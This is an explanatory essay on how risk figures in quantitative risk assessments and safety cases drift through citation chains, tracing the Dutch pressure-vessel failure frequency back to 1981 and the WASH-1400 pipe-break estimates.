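# How unverified risk estimates spread through citations in safety assessments

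## How a risk figure passes from one report to the next

Many of the probabilities in safety assessments come from earlier documents, and a finding or figure can change meaning when it is cited. This happened in surgery. One analysis of operations to remove objects from the rectum examined the size of the object, with a figure of 10 cm, and found that size did not significantly predict whether removal through the anus would fail. According to a 2026 review, *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, four later publications presented non-significant findings from that analysis as predictors of failure, and one of the four also changed the 10 cm from the size of an object to a distance inside the body.

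A risk figure is the estimated probability or frequency of a harmful event, or a number used to calculate it. Documents that each take the figure from an earlier one form a citation chain. The origin is the document in which somebody first measured, calculated, judged or assumed the figure.

### Why safety assessments borrow their figures

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) calculates how often accidents will happen at an installation and what they will do. Nuclear engineers do the same work under the names probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The analyst lists the events that could start an accident and gives each a frequency. The next step is to multiply that frequency by the probability of everything else that must go wrong, and then to add up the sequences that end in the same outcome. For a single sequence:

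accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × probability of each further condition

A hypothetical site has 20 tanks, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of rupturing in a year of service. One rupture in ten ignites, and people are nearby half the time. The frequency of a fire with people present is then 20 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.00001 per year. Because the terms multiply, an ignition probability that is five times too low makes the result five times too low, even if the other terms are accurate.

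The site's own records are too limited to establish the rupture rate. Twenty tanks over 30 years give 600 vessel-years, and at the calculation's rate of 1 in 100,000 per vessel-year, the expected number of ruptures is 0.006. A record of no ruptures therefore proves very little. By a standard rule of thumb, zero events in *n* vessel-years put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 200, or 500 times the rate in the calculation. Supporting 1 in 100,000 by counting alone would take roughly 300,000 vessel-years without a rupture. So the analyst borrows a generic failure frequency, a standard rate for that type of equipment, and may adjust it by judgement for local conditions.

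*Component Failure Data Handbook* (Gentillon, 1991) provides generic failure rates for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of American nuclear plants, based on plant data from published PRAs and a selection of other sources. A new PRA that uses the handbook thus takes figures that came from older PRAs. There is nothing wrong with this in itself, since pooling data is the only way to gather enough experience, but it puts the analyst at least two documents away from the plant where the pump or valve failed. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body of the American power industry, therefore treats a traceable data analysis as one of the primary tasks behind a PRA, with well-founded industry information supplementing a plant's own data where needed.

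A safety case is broader than a QRA and often contains one. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. Reasoning connects claims, such as that the fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults, to evidence such as test results, calculations and operating experience. ONR wants the evidence to be verifiable, and it wants the case to state its assumptions and point out where it is optimistic or weak.

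A safety case has to use borrowed figures for the same reason as a QRA, and a figure can also pass through several documents within the case. ONR describes a typical case as a pyramid of documents, with test records and analysis reports at the bottom and one overall safety report at the top, which should make sense on its own. A manager who reads only the top report sees the number without the record it came from.

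### What readers assume about a cited figure

People read a number differently once it has a reference behind it. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, describe the natural assumption about published research that the cited work exists and supports the statement. With a risk figure, readers can easily also assume that somebody originally measured or calculated the number and that it fits the system under assessment, but a citation guarantees neither.

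Readers now also need to check that a cited source exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and compared the share of untraceable titles before and after large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, came into wide use. From the excess, they estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

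Another audit found far fewer fake references. Columbia University researchers found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, and the rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre. The Columbia team counted individual references that looked fake, whereas Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from a statistical excess, which may explain part of the gap. Both audits found a steep rise. In the nuclear field, ONR expects a safety case to disclose where its writers used AI, including for drafting text.

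### Greenberg's citation network

Most doubtful claims have real sources behind them, and a study from medicine shows how such a claim can gain authority. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about the muscle disease sporadic inclusion body myositis. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or as fact.

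Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical index PubMed for every English-language paper that might discuss β amyloid or two related molecules in connection with muscle disease. The search found 766 papers, of which 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg extracted every statement of the belief and the 675 citations attached to those statements, and classified 636 of the citations as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those that reported experimental data on the question. Greenberg then built a network with the papers as points and the citations as links, and used software to count the chains of citations leading from one paper to another, called citation paths. The software also calculated which papers had the most authority, much as a search engine ranks web pages.

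The ten most authoritative papers all took the belief to be true. Greenberg found three kinds of distortion behind that result.

Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. In Greenberg's study, four papers with data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to experimental data, while six papers whose data weakened or refuted it received 6%. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in a type of sample that normally contains thousands of fibres. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical papers available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

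Amplification is the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the question. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while supportive citation paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. One review article lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%. This means that a risk figure can appear in dozens of documents without any new measurement.

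Invention covers several ways of creating an apparent fact through citation alone. One laboratory paper had suggested that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations supporting this claim were to papers that did not discuss timing. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the belief, although it had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

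The distortions also reached documents used to make decisions. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and the agency released nine. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Only one of the nine proposals' 23 citations to experimental data was to critical content. One proposal justified focusing on β amyloid by calling the build-up of its precursor an early event in the disease. It cited two papers, but one had presented this as a hypothesis and the other as likely.

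This example comes from biomedicine, and the claim is qualitative, so it has no digits or units that could change. Greenberg examined only what the belief rested on and did no experiments to test whether it is true. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies the same method to research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, and reports a similar pattern. Authors who favoured the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. Neither claim was chosen at random, so the two cases show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

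### How often papers misreport their sources

Error rates are easier to measure. Researchers take a sample of references and compare each source with what the citing paper attributes to it. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations, and found that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). "Quotations" here include any claim credited to a source.

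Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, affected 8.0% of quotations. Minor errors affected 7.8%; one paper, for example, reported "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rates have not improved since the 1980s. They vary widely between studies (the rate in a new study would probably fall between 5% and 46%), so the average is not a reliable estimate for any particular field.

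Wakeling and colleagues surveyed 2,648 authors, each of whom judged one real citation of their own work. They judged 16.6% of the citations inaccurate, with no significant difference between disciplines. Authors with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the result is very close to the medical one. Closer to safety engineering, the same article cites an error rate of 13% among works that refer to a book on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In psychology, *Telephone Games* (2026) cites a check of 3,347 claims, 9.5% of which completely mischaracterised the earlier research.

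These rates are for scholarly writing and do not cover QRAs or safety cases, whose authors may be more careful or may have fewer outside readers to catch their mistakes. As an illustration, if each copying step carried an independent 8% chance of a major error, a figure would have a 78% chance of passing through three steps without one and a 66% chance of passing through five. Real errors are not independent, and an author who goes back to the original source can correct errors from all the earlier steps.

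The reference list may also misrepresent how long the citation chain is. In a secondary quotation, an author cites a source, such as a review, that only repeats someone else's result. Baethge and Jergas put secondary quotations at 5.3%. The opposite practice, in which an author learns of a source through an intermediate paper but cites only the original, is harder to spot. The chain then looks one step long, and any error from the intermediate paper is attributed to the original. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) tries to detect this practice by comparing texts and reference lists.

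### Five ways a figure goes wrong

Between its origin and a later report, a number can go wrong in five main ways:

- The number or unit changes: a table of earlier surgical results turned 98 abdominal procedures into 168.
- A caveat drops out: a factor with no significant effect comes back as a predictor.
- The definition changes: a count of abscesses becomes a count of patients.
- The figure leaves its setting: an ignition probability from a few accidental releases goes into the QRA of a different kind of site.
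- An assumption comes back as a finding: deposits that "may" appear early become deposits that do.

Comparing digits and units will catch an altered number, but the other errors can leave every digit unchanged. To find those, the reader has to check the passage around the number in the original source for what the authors counted, where they counted it, and what reservations they had.

### Unverified is not the same as false

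A figure is unverified until someone has compared it with its original source and checked how that source arrived at it. An unverified figure is not necessarily false, since a guess that six reports have copied may be right. An accurate copy, meanwhile, may repeat a badly measured rate. Baethge and Jergas caution that a wrong quotation does not automatically invalidate a claim, and that a correct quotation is worth little if the cited work is unsound.

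A failed check therefore doesn't justify replacing the figure with a higher or lower one, but it does make the figure more uncertain. How much that matters depends on the decision. The unverified value can stand for now if the hypothetical tank site would meet its safety limit even with an ignition probability five times higher. But if the site only just meets the limit at the cited value, its approval depends on a document that nobody has opened.

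### The order of checks

To check a risk figure, a reader first finds its origin. The failure rates of pressure vessels are a well-documented example to practise on. The reader then compares the number, unit and definition with the original, and asks whether the equipment, setting and period still match the present use. Next, the reader looks at other sources that give a similar figure. If they all copied the same origin, they count as one piece of evidence. The reader then asks whether the original number is a count, a calculation, an expert judgement or an assumption. The same questions, in the same order, apply to the probabilities in AI policy documents, in surveys about AI catastrophe and in AI developers' safety cases and risk reports. Readers should record their answers beside the figure so that the next author who uses it can see what has already been checked.

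## Tracing a figure to its source

A quantitative risk assessment (QRA) usually contains more borrowed figures than anyone has time to trace, and many of them could be badly wrong without changing the decision. The figures to trace first are those that, if wrong by a plausible amount, would move the result across the risk limit.

### Choosing which figures to trace

Dutch planning law, for example, prohibits houses and schools where accidents at a hazardous site would kill an unprotected person with a frequency above one in a million (10⁻⁶) per year. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, report that authorities apply this limit as a pass-or-fail test. Moving the calculated 10⁻⁶ line by a few metres can therefore decide whether a plan is acceptable.

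Suppose a council wants to build houses at a spot where the QRA gives a total risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, 20% below the limit. Rupture of a storage vessel contributes 6 × 10⁻⁷, pipework 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and a loading hose 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. For each of these, the analyst can work out how many times too low the cited frequency would have to be for the total to reach the limit:

break-even factor = 1 + (limit − total) ÷ contribution

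The analyst then compares that factor with the plausible error in the figure. The ranking for this invented case follows.

| Input | Contribution per year | Break-even factor | Plausible error | Total with that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel rupture | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 | 4 times too low | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Loading hose | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 10 times too low | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pipework | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 | 2 times too low | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

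If vessels rupture four times as often as the cited figure implies, they contribute 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, the total rises to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the council cannot build. A rupture frequency only a third higher than the cited figure would also prevent it from building. The hose contributes least, but it ranks above the pipework because its frequency is so uncertain. The plan would still pass if the pipework figure doubled.

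The plausible error can only be a rough estimate, since nobody has traced anything yet. One guide is the spread between the figures that different authorities publish for the same equipment. The example's factor of four is the ratio between the British regulator's frequency for catastrophic vessel failure and the Dutch frequency for an instantaneous release.

An ignition probability may enter many accident sequences, in which case its contribution is the sum of theirs. If it enters every sequence in the example, an error of 25% is enough to reach the limit. Other inputs don't just multiply the result, so the analyst has to change them and run the model again. The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), which maintains the country's calculation method, did this for its assumption that a release lasts at most 1,800 seconds. According to RIVM's *Verslag Praktijkgroep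 Instrumenten Omgevingsveiligheid* (2026), the minutes of a meeting with users of the method, the duration matters mainly for toxic liquids and for toxic gases liquefied by cooling. An analyst should therefore check that figure early for a refrigerated ammonia terminal but can leave it until later for a propane depot.

Small errors matter more than the table suggests when the decision depends on a distance. The Dutch method uses three standard releases to represent everything that can happen to a storage tank. Uijt de Haag and colleagues point out that the calculated risk may therefore hardly vary over hundreds of metres, so a slightly higher failure frequency can move the 10⁻⁶ line much farther from the tank.

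### From boilers to gas tanks

The vessel rupture frequency comes first in the example, and the history of the real Dutch figure for pressure vessels can be followed over half a century. At each link in the citation chain, the reader opens the cited document, finds the passage, and writes down the number, its unit, what it covers and any reason given for changing it. The reader repeats this until they reach the figure's origin.

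A reader today would start from the calculation rules that Dutch analysts have to follow. The October 2020 version, RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module I* (2020), gives three frequencies for a pressurised storage tank above ground:

- 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for the instantaneous release of everything in the tank
- 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for the release of everything in ten minutes
- 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year for a leak through a hole 10 mm across

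The first two frequencies are halves of one figure. A footnote in the rules defines "catastrophic failure" as the sum of the instantaneous and ten-minute releases, which is 10⁻⁶. The Flemish government (Vlaamse overheid) explains in its own guidance that analysts model the sudden failure of a vessel in two ways and divide its frequency between them purely for calculation. Anyone who quotes 5 × 10⁻⁷ as "the Dutch rupture frequency" is therefore giving only half the total.

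Before 2020, the same pair of numbers appeared in the manual for risk calculations under the External Safety Decree (Bevi), which the government made compulsory in 2008. The numbers were also in the Purple Book, a national guideline of 1999, and in a 1994 manual from IPO, the association of Dutch provinces. They had appeared earlier in the COVO study of 1981, which calculated the risks of six industrial sites in Rijnmond, the port area of Rotterdam. COVO drew on a survey of boilers that Phillips and Warwick made for nuclear purposes.

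| Document | Frequency per vessel-year | What it covers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Warwick | 7 × 10⁻⁵; after screening, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Catastrophic failure of boilers | Origin of the count: 7 failures in 100,300 vessel-years, of which screening left 2 |
| COVO study, 1981 | 10⁻⁶ | Catastrophic failure of pressure vessels at chemical sites | Different equipment; a division by ten without an explanation |
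| IPO manual, 1994 | Standard values for safety reports | Hazardous sites across the country | A study of six sites gave way to a national standard |
| Purple Book, 1999 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Instantaneous release + release in ten minutes | Two releases share the total of 10⁻⁶ |
| Bevi manual, from 2008 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ | As in the Purple Book | Nothing in the numbers; the method became compulsory |
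| Calculation rules, October 2020 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ | As in the Purple Book | Nothing in the numbers |

The weak link is between the boiler data and COVO. The COVO figure is a twentieth of the screened boiler rate and a seventieth of the unscreened one, so the division by ten explains only part of the difference. Chance does not easily explain it either. Two failures in 100,300 vessel-years give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and COVO's 10⁻⁶ is below that range. If the boilers' true failure rate were 10⁻⁶ per year, a survey of that size would find two or more failures only about once in 200 attempts.

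The lower number may have been justified. A storage tank at outdoor temperature operates under milder conditions than a boiler, and judging it ten times safer could have been reasonable. But COVO gives no argument that a later reader could test, so its figure is a judgement, even though it traces back to a count of real failures.

The people who run the Dutch method have acknowledged this kind of gap. Beerens, Post and Uijt de Haag (2006), in *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA*, used a historical review to assess whether the frequencies in Dutch land-use planning were credible and valid. Citing that review, Uijt de Haag and colleagues, all at RIVM, wrote in 2013 that most of the scenarios and frequencies in the manual dated from the 1980s and the original data from the 1960s. They added that the sources of the data and the reasons for particular choices were not always very well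 recorded.

*A Pooled Knowledge Basis on Pressure Equipment Failures to Improve Risk Management* (Bragatto, Ansaldi and Delle Site, 2013) describes the Purple Book's frequencies as the result of discussions between officials. It summarises the evidence behind those discussions as old data combined with expert judgement, citing *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book* (Pasman, 2011). The 2013 paper also dates the Purple Book to 1997, while RIVM dates it to 1999. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, but it could lead a reader to look for the wrong edition.

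### What the default leaves out

An analyst cannot tell from a failure frequency alone which equipment it covers. The Dutch default for a pressure tank includes the shell, the welded stubs, the instrument lines and the connections up to the first flange. Pipework beyond that flange and the pressure relief valve need separate frequencies, so an analyst who copies only the tank figure leaves them out.

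The default also assumes a well-run site, with a working safety management system and enough precautions against every foreseeable way the equipment might fail. RIVM's rules do not allow a lower frequency for excellent management or set a fixed higher one for poor management, but RIVM warns that standard frequencies are unreliable for a badly managed site.

Several causes of failure lie outside the default altogether, and the rules treat them differently:

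- For runaway chemical reactions, the analyst must add a separate scenario with its own probability and effects. The exceptions are sites where no such reaction is known, where its lethal effects would stay within the fence, or where the company has reliable measures to prevent it.
- Collisions with vehicles and cranes need no extra scenario if barriers, speed limits and similar precautions prevent a release.
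- The analyst must add aircraft crashes where they are frequent enough to matter beside the default, and wind turbine failures where the tank stands within the range of a thrown blade.
- Floods, earthquakes and hurricanes need no addition as long as the installation meets the standards for good practice.
- Sabotage needs no addition as long as the site follows current security policy.

Analysts account for aircraft by adding the local risk from crashing aircraft to the default frequency of instantaneous release. At a hypothetical site under a flight path, a local crash risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year would double the frequency from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per year. An analyst who copied the default from a report on a site far from any airport would understate this frequency by half.

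What a frequency covers can also change while the number stays the same. The 2020 rules give a nearby high-pressure gas pipeline as an example of an outside cause that the analyst must count. In March 2026 RIVM told users that accidents with hazardous substances elsewhere, including pipeline accidents, do not belong in the calculation, and that it would amend the rules. The same frequency could therefore have different meanings in two reports that cite different editions.

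### The British figure

The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses 2 × 10⁻⁶ per vessel-year for catastrophic failure. Nussey's comparison of the British and Dutch figures shows that both depend on a tenfold reduction, so it would be a mistake to treat the British figure as measured and the Dutch one as a guess. One difference is that HSE's reduction has had an outside review, which later readers can examine along with the number.

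HSE's figure is four times the Dutch frequency for an instantaneous release, but only twice the Dutch total for catastrophic failure. Two is the fairer ratio if the ten-minute release counts as part of the same event, as it does in the Dutch definition. In the invented planning case, the choice of ratio doesn't change the outcome, because even doubling the vessel's contribution gives a total of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the limit. But if the vessel and everything else each contributed 3 × 10⁻⁷, the definition would decide the outcome, because the plan would be acceptable with a factor of two but not with a factor of four.

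Bragatto and colleagues, who work at the Italian body that oversees pressure equipment, compared several national collections of failure rates. They found the British frequencies systematically higher than the Dutch and Flemish ones and attributed this to a more cautious approach. They also examined five years of inspection records for some 46,000 pieces of equipment in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. Those records seemed to support the British figures, but they contained too few catastrophic failures to draw any conclusions about ruptures, which matter most here.

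According to the same article, figures from the COVO study and its British counterpart, a study of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, were still in use in 2013 because nobody had anything better. Since the Purple Book, British and Dutch researchers have also jointly examined whether they could update such rates. HSE's *The major accident failure rates project* describes this work.

### Evidence that the figure may be about right

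O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004), in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure*, made the best attempt to check the failure frequency of tanks that store liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) for heating or transport. They studied "cold catastrophic failure", in which a manufacturing defect grows until the tank breaks open during normal operation. Most published rates for this were around 10⁻⁶ per vessel-year, and they noted that these rates were extended by judgement from a few primary sources.

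They searched ten accident databases with more than 50,000 entries, or roughly 20,000 separate events once duplicates are removed. Four looked relevant:

- a British carbon dioxide tank that failed in 1986 and operated at −30 °C or below
- a Japanese propane tank in which hydrogen sulphide had helped a crack to grow
- an American degassing drum that burst because of a badly designed vent line
- an American vessel for natural gas liquids whose relief valve had jammed shut with corrosion products

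O'Donnell and colleagues judged all four almost certainly irrelevant to an LPG tank in normal service, although they could not conclusively rule out the carbon dioxide tank.

They compared this with the number of tanks in service. Large tanks, those holding more than 6,600 kg, had accumulated about 3.36 million vessel-years worldwide, over 30 times as many as the boiler survey covered. With no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ per vessel-year. If the doubtful case counts as one failure, the average rate is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The Dutch total of 10⁻⁶ lies between those two limits, and HSE's 2 × 10⁻⁶ lies above both. The unexplained division by ten therefore seems to have produced a figure that is, if anything, too high for large LPG tanks in normal operation.

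A second line of evidence came from a fracture model. The engineers simulated tanks with random defects and material strengths and checked which would fail in service. They then checked which of those would already have failed the proof test, in which the manufacturer fills a new vessel with water at well above its design pressure. For a large tank in Scotland, 7,003 of ten million simulations ended in failure when the engineers left out the test. The test would have caught all but 58 of these, and five remained once the model also included the protective stresses that the test leaves around small cracks. The model gave failure rates of 10⁻⁷ per year or less for large tanks and around 10⁻⁹ for small ones.

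The study is good evidence for a narrow claim. It left out external corrosion, fire, impact and earthquakes, and it assumed clean gas that does not damage the steel from inside. In the model, raising the pressure from normal to the safety valve's setting made failure about a hundred times more likely. The low rates therefore depend on such episodes being rare, and the engineers had only anecdotal information about that. The number of vessel-years is an estimate from industry figures. If the databases had missed three bursts of large tanks, the average rate would rise to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, almost the Dutch figure. The oil company BP helped fund the work and contributed technically. These limits don't make the result wrong, but a reader who wants to apply it to tanks of chlorine or ammonia, which the Dutch default also covers, would have to argue that case separately.

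Early Italian data show how much the definition of failure matters. Bragatto and colleagues report ten major failures in a decade among 1.6 million small LPG tanks, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year. O'Donnell and colleagues put the rate for small LPG tanks at around 10⁻⁹. The first figure is several hundred times the second, but it covers major failures with a loss of contents, while the second covers only vessels that break open without any outside cause. A report that cited either figure as "the failure rate of small LPG tanks" would quote the number accurately but could badly mislead its readers.

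The 2004 paper also gives two different statistical rates for small tanks, 10⁻⁸ in the abstract and 10⁻⁹ in the results section. The higher value is close to the upper confidence limits in the paper's tables, so the engineers may have rounded up out of caution, but they do not explain the difference. Two later reports could cite the paper correctly and still disagree by a factor of ten if one used the abstract and the other used the results.

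Even an accurate vessel frequency would not show whether the final risk is too high or too low. The Dutch calculation assumes a person who stands outdoors, unprotected, all day, every day of the year. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a guide to the method's scope and limits, compares this with an average resident who spends about 90% of the time indoors. The assumption raises the calculated risk and may compensate for a frequency that is too low. For gas cloud explosions, however, it lowers the calculated risk, because in the model people indoors are more likely to die when buildings collapse.

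### Why the number has been hard to change

In a comparison published in 2001, consultancies calculated significantly different risks even though they all had the Purple Book. The Dutch government responded by prescribing one manual and one computer program, Safeti-NL, so that two analysts would get the same answer for the same site, and so that arguments about the method would take place nationally instead of in every permit application. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that this worked and that users valued it. But it also made the results look more certain than they were, because users could take agreement between calculations as a sign of accuracy when it came from using the same inputs.

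A compulsory figure is hard to correct. Changing the program means changing the law, and the authorities have to survey the consequences for land-use planning before any change to the models. If the vessel frequency went up, the 10⁻⁶ line around existing sites would move outwards, possibly across houses that were acceptable when they were built. RIVM's 2026 guide says that the ministry does not always prescribe new findings, or not immediately, because of the consequences for planning and because some existing situations might need remedial action. An older version of the rules can therefore remain legally binding after a newer one exists. RIVM is describing the method as a whole, not the pressure-vessel figure specifically, but the same reasons apply to that figure.

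Analysts have little room to correct the figure. The 2020 rules allowed them to propose a different frequency for a tank with unusually good protection if they supported it with case histories or a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure). According to the 2026 guide, the law does not let analysts depart from prescribed inputs such as failure frequencies.

A Dutch QRA in 2026 almost certainly still uses the 1999 figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each of the two large releases. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat van 10 december 2024* (2024), a ministerial order published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, brought in the January 2025 version of the calculation rules and a newer version of Safeti-NL. When RIVM went through its work on failure frequencies at the March 2026 meeting, it did not list pressure tanks. It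 had just studied LPG unloading, planned to study chemical pipelines that year, and would turn to unpressurised tanks after finishing with loading and unloading.

The study of LPG unloading shows what can happen when someone re-examines a figure from COVO. RIVM considered the existing frequencies outdated and commissioned a search for newer data, which came from the United States and showed a higher frequency. RIVM decided not to raise the Dutch figure because it considered procedures and safeguards in the Netherlands better. That may be correct, but the minutes record it as an impression and give no measurement of how much better they are. Unless the full report includes one, RIVM kept the old figure on the basis of another judgement.

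RIVM got further with the 1,800-second limit on the duration of a release. It traced the limit to the IPO manual of 1994 but found no justification there. The limit may have assumed that the fire brigade would have intervened by then, but interviews showed that half an hour is often unrealistic. RIVM is now considering a default of one hour, which would increase the calculated risk for some substances. Two weeks after that meeting, its guide to the method still justified the limit on the grounds that somebody can close valves or cover evaporating pools within 1,800 seconds, and mentioned only in a footnote that RIVM was investigating the basis for this assumption.

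An analyst who has to use a prescribed figure can still show how much the result depends on it. In the invented planning case, the analyst would calculate the risk with the Dutch frequency for the permit, then show a second calculation with the British frequency beside it. The council would see a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷ in the first and above 10⁻⁶ in the second, and would know that its decision depends on a division by ten made in 1981.

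## Deciding whether an old figure still applies

The Dutch tank frequency goes back to a survey of boilers, but an analyst who knows where a figure came from must still decide whether to keep using it. That depends on whether the equipment is the same, whether it still fails by the same mechanisms, whether the figure counts the same event, and what has happened since. All four questions arise for the frequency of a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a break in a reactor's cooling circuit that lets the coolant escape. For decades, many plant studies took this frequency from a single American report published in 1975.

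### Estimating breaks that nobody had seen

The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually cited as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it, commercial reactors had run for only about 150 years in total. In *Reliability of Piping System Components*, a review for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate SKI, Nyman, Erixon and colleagues (1996) report that the team also used about 40 years of operation from experimental reactors, 1,200 from military ones, and records from ordinary power stations and other industries.

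No large pipe had broken in those 1,390 reactor-years. One break in that time would be a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, so the true rate was probably not much higher. The Swedish review prints the upper limit as 7.0 × 10⁻⁷, but 1,390 reactor-years are too few to justify a limit that low. The exponent is probably a misprint, and anyone who copied it would have a limit a thousand times too low.

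A General Electric study of power-station records covered about 10,000 plant-years and 400 real pipe failures. Of these, 20 (5%) were catastrophic, a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ per plant-year. The 1975 team estimated that about 10% of a nuclear plant's piping could cause a LOCA, and that 53% of that piping was over 100 mm in diameter. Multiplying the catastrophic failure rate by these two fractions gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, almost exactly the median the team adopted for large breaks.

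The match may be a coincidence. Nyman and colleagues could not tell from the documentation how far the team relied on these records. NRC staff wrote in *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development* (2004) that the estimates rested on oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length. The original data volume, the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), has sections on nuclear, American utility and British pipes and on "other reported" failure rates, but none specifically on pipelines. The two official accounts therefore disagree about which pipes the figure describes.

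The study gave a median for each size of break, with a range that extended a factor of ten in each direction:

| Break | Pipe diameter | Median per year | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12–50 mm | 1 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Medium | 50–150 mm | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Large | over 150 mm | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

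The means follow from the medians because the study assumed a lognormal distribution. This distribution has a long upper tail, which makes the mean 2.7 times the median when the range is this wide.

The 1975 team wrote in the data volume that a risk assessment could tolerate errors of about a factor of ten, and warned that the data might not be detailed or accurate enough for general reliability calculations. An analyst who uses the same figures to decide which welds to inspect is using them for a more demanding purpose than the team intended.

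### What the regulator withdrew

In 1977 the NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its September 1978 report, the group praised the study's method and recommended using it more widely, but could not determine whether the calculated accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in those probabilities, partly because of gaps in the data and faulty statistics. It also found the study hard to follow and said the executive summary described the contents poorly.

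In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall reactor accident risk reliable. It did not withdraw the component data. The commissioners told their staff to use the parts of the study where the data and methods were good enough, which left that judgement to each user. A later report that cites a WASH-1400 pipe frequency is therefore using a number that the NRC neither retracted nor approved for every use, and its range is of the kind that the Lewis group considered too narrow.

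### The same numbers in later studies

A German risk study of 1980 used 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for large breaks, 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ for medium ones and 2.7 × 10⁻³ for small ones. Nyman and colleagues describe these values as the outcome of a thorough evaluation of operating experience, and as somewhat higher than the American medians. For all three sizes, they equal the means of the American distributions in WASH-1400 to two digits. The German team may have examined a good deal of new data, but its published numbers could have been calculated from WASH-1400 alone. A reader who compared the German means with the American medians would see different figures and might take the German ones as fresh evidence.

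A late-1980s NRC study of five American plants gives the same three numbers for Peach Bottom. Early Swedish studies mostly used about 10⁻⁴ for large breaks, a figure that also came from WASH-1400.

Some analysts departed from the old values, and they may have gone too far. Studies of two reactors at Oskarshamn in Sweden put the frequency of large breaks at about 10⁻⁷ per year, on the grounds that a pipe would leak noticeably before it broke. SKI never accepted this. The second phase of the German study used fracture mechanics, the calculation of how cracks grow, to estimate a combined value below 10⁻⁷ for medium and large breaks.

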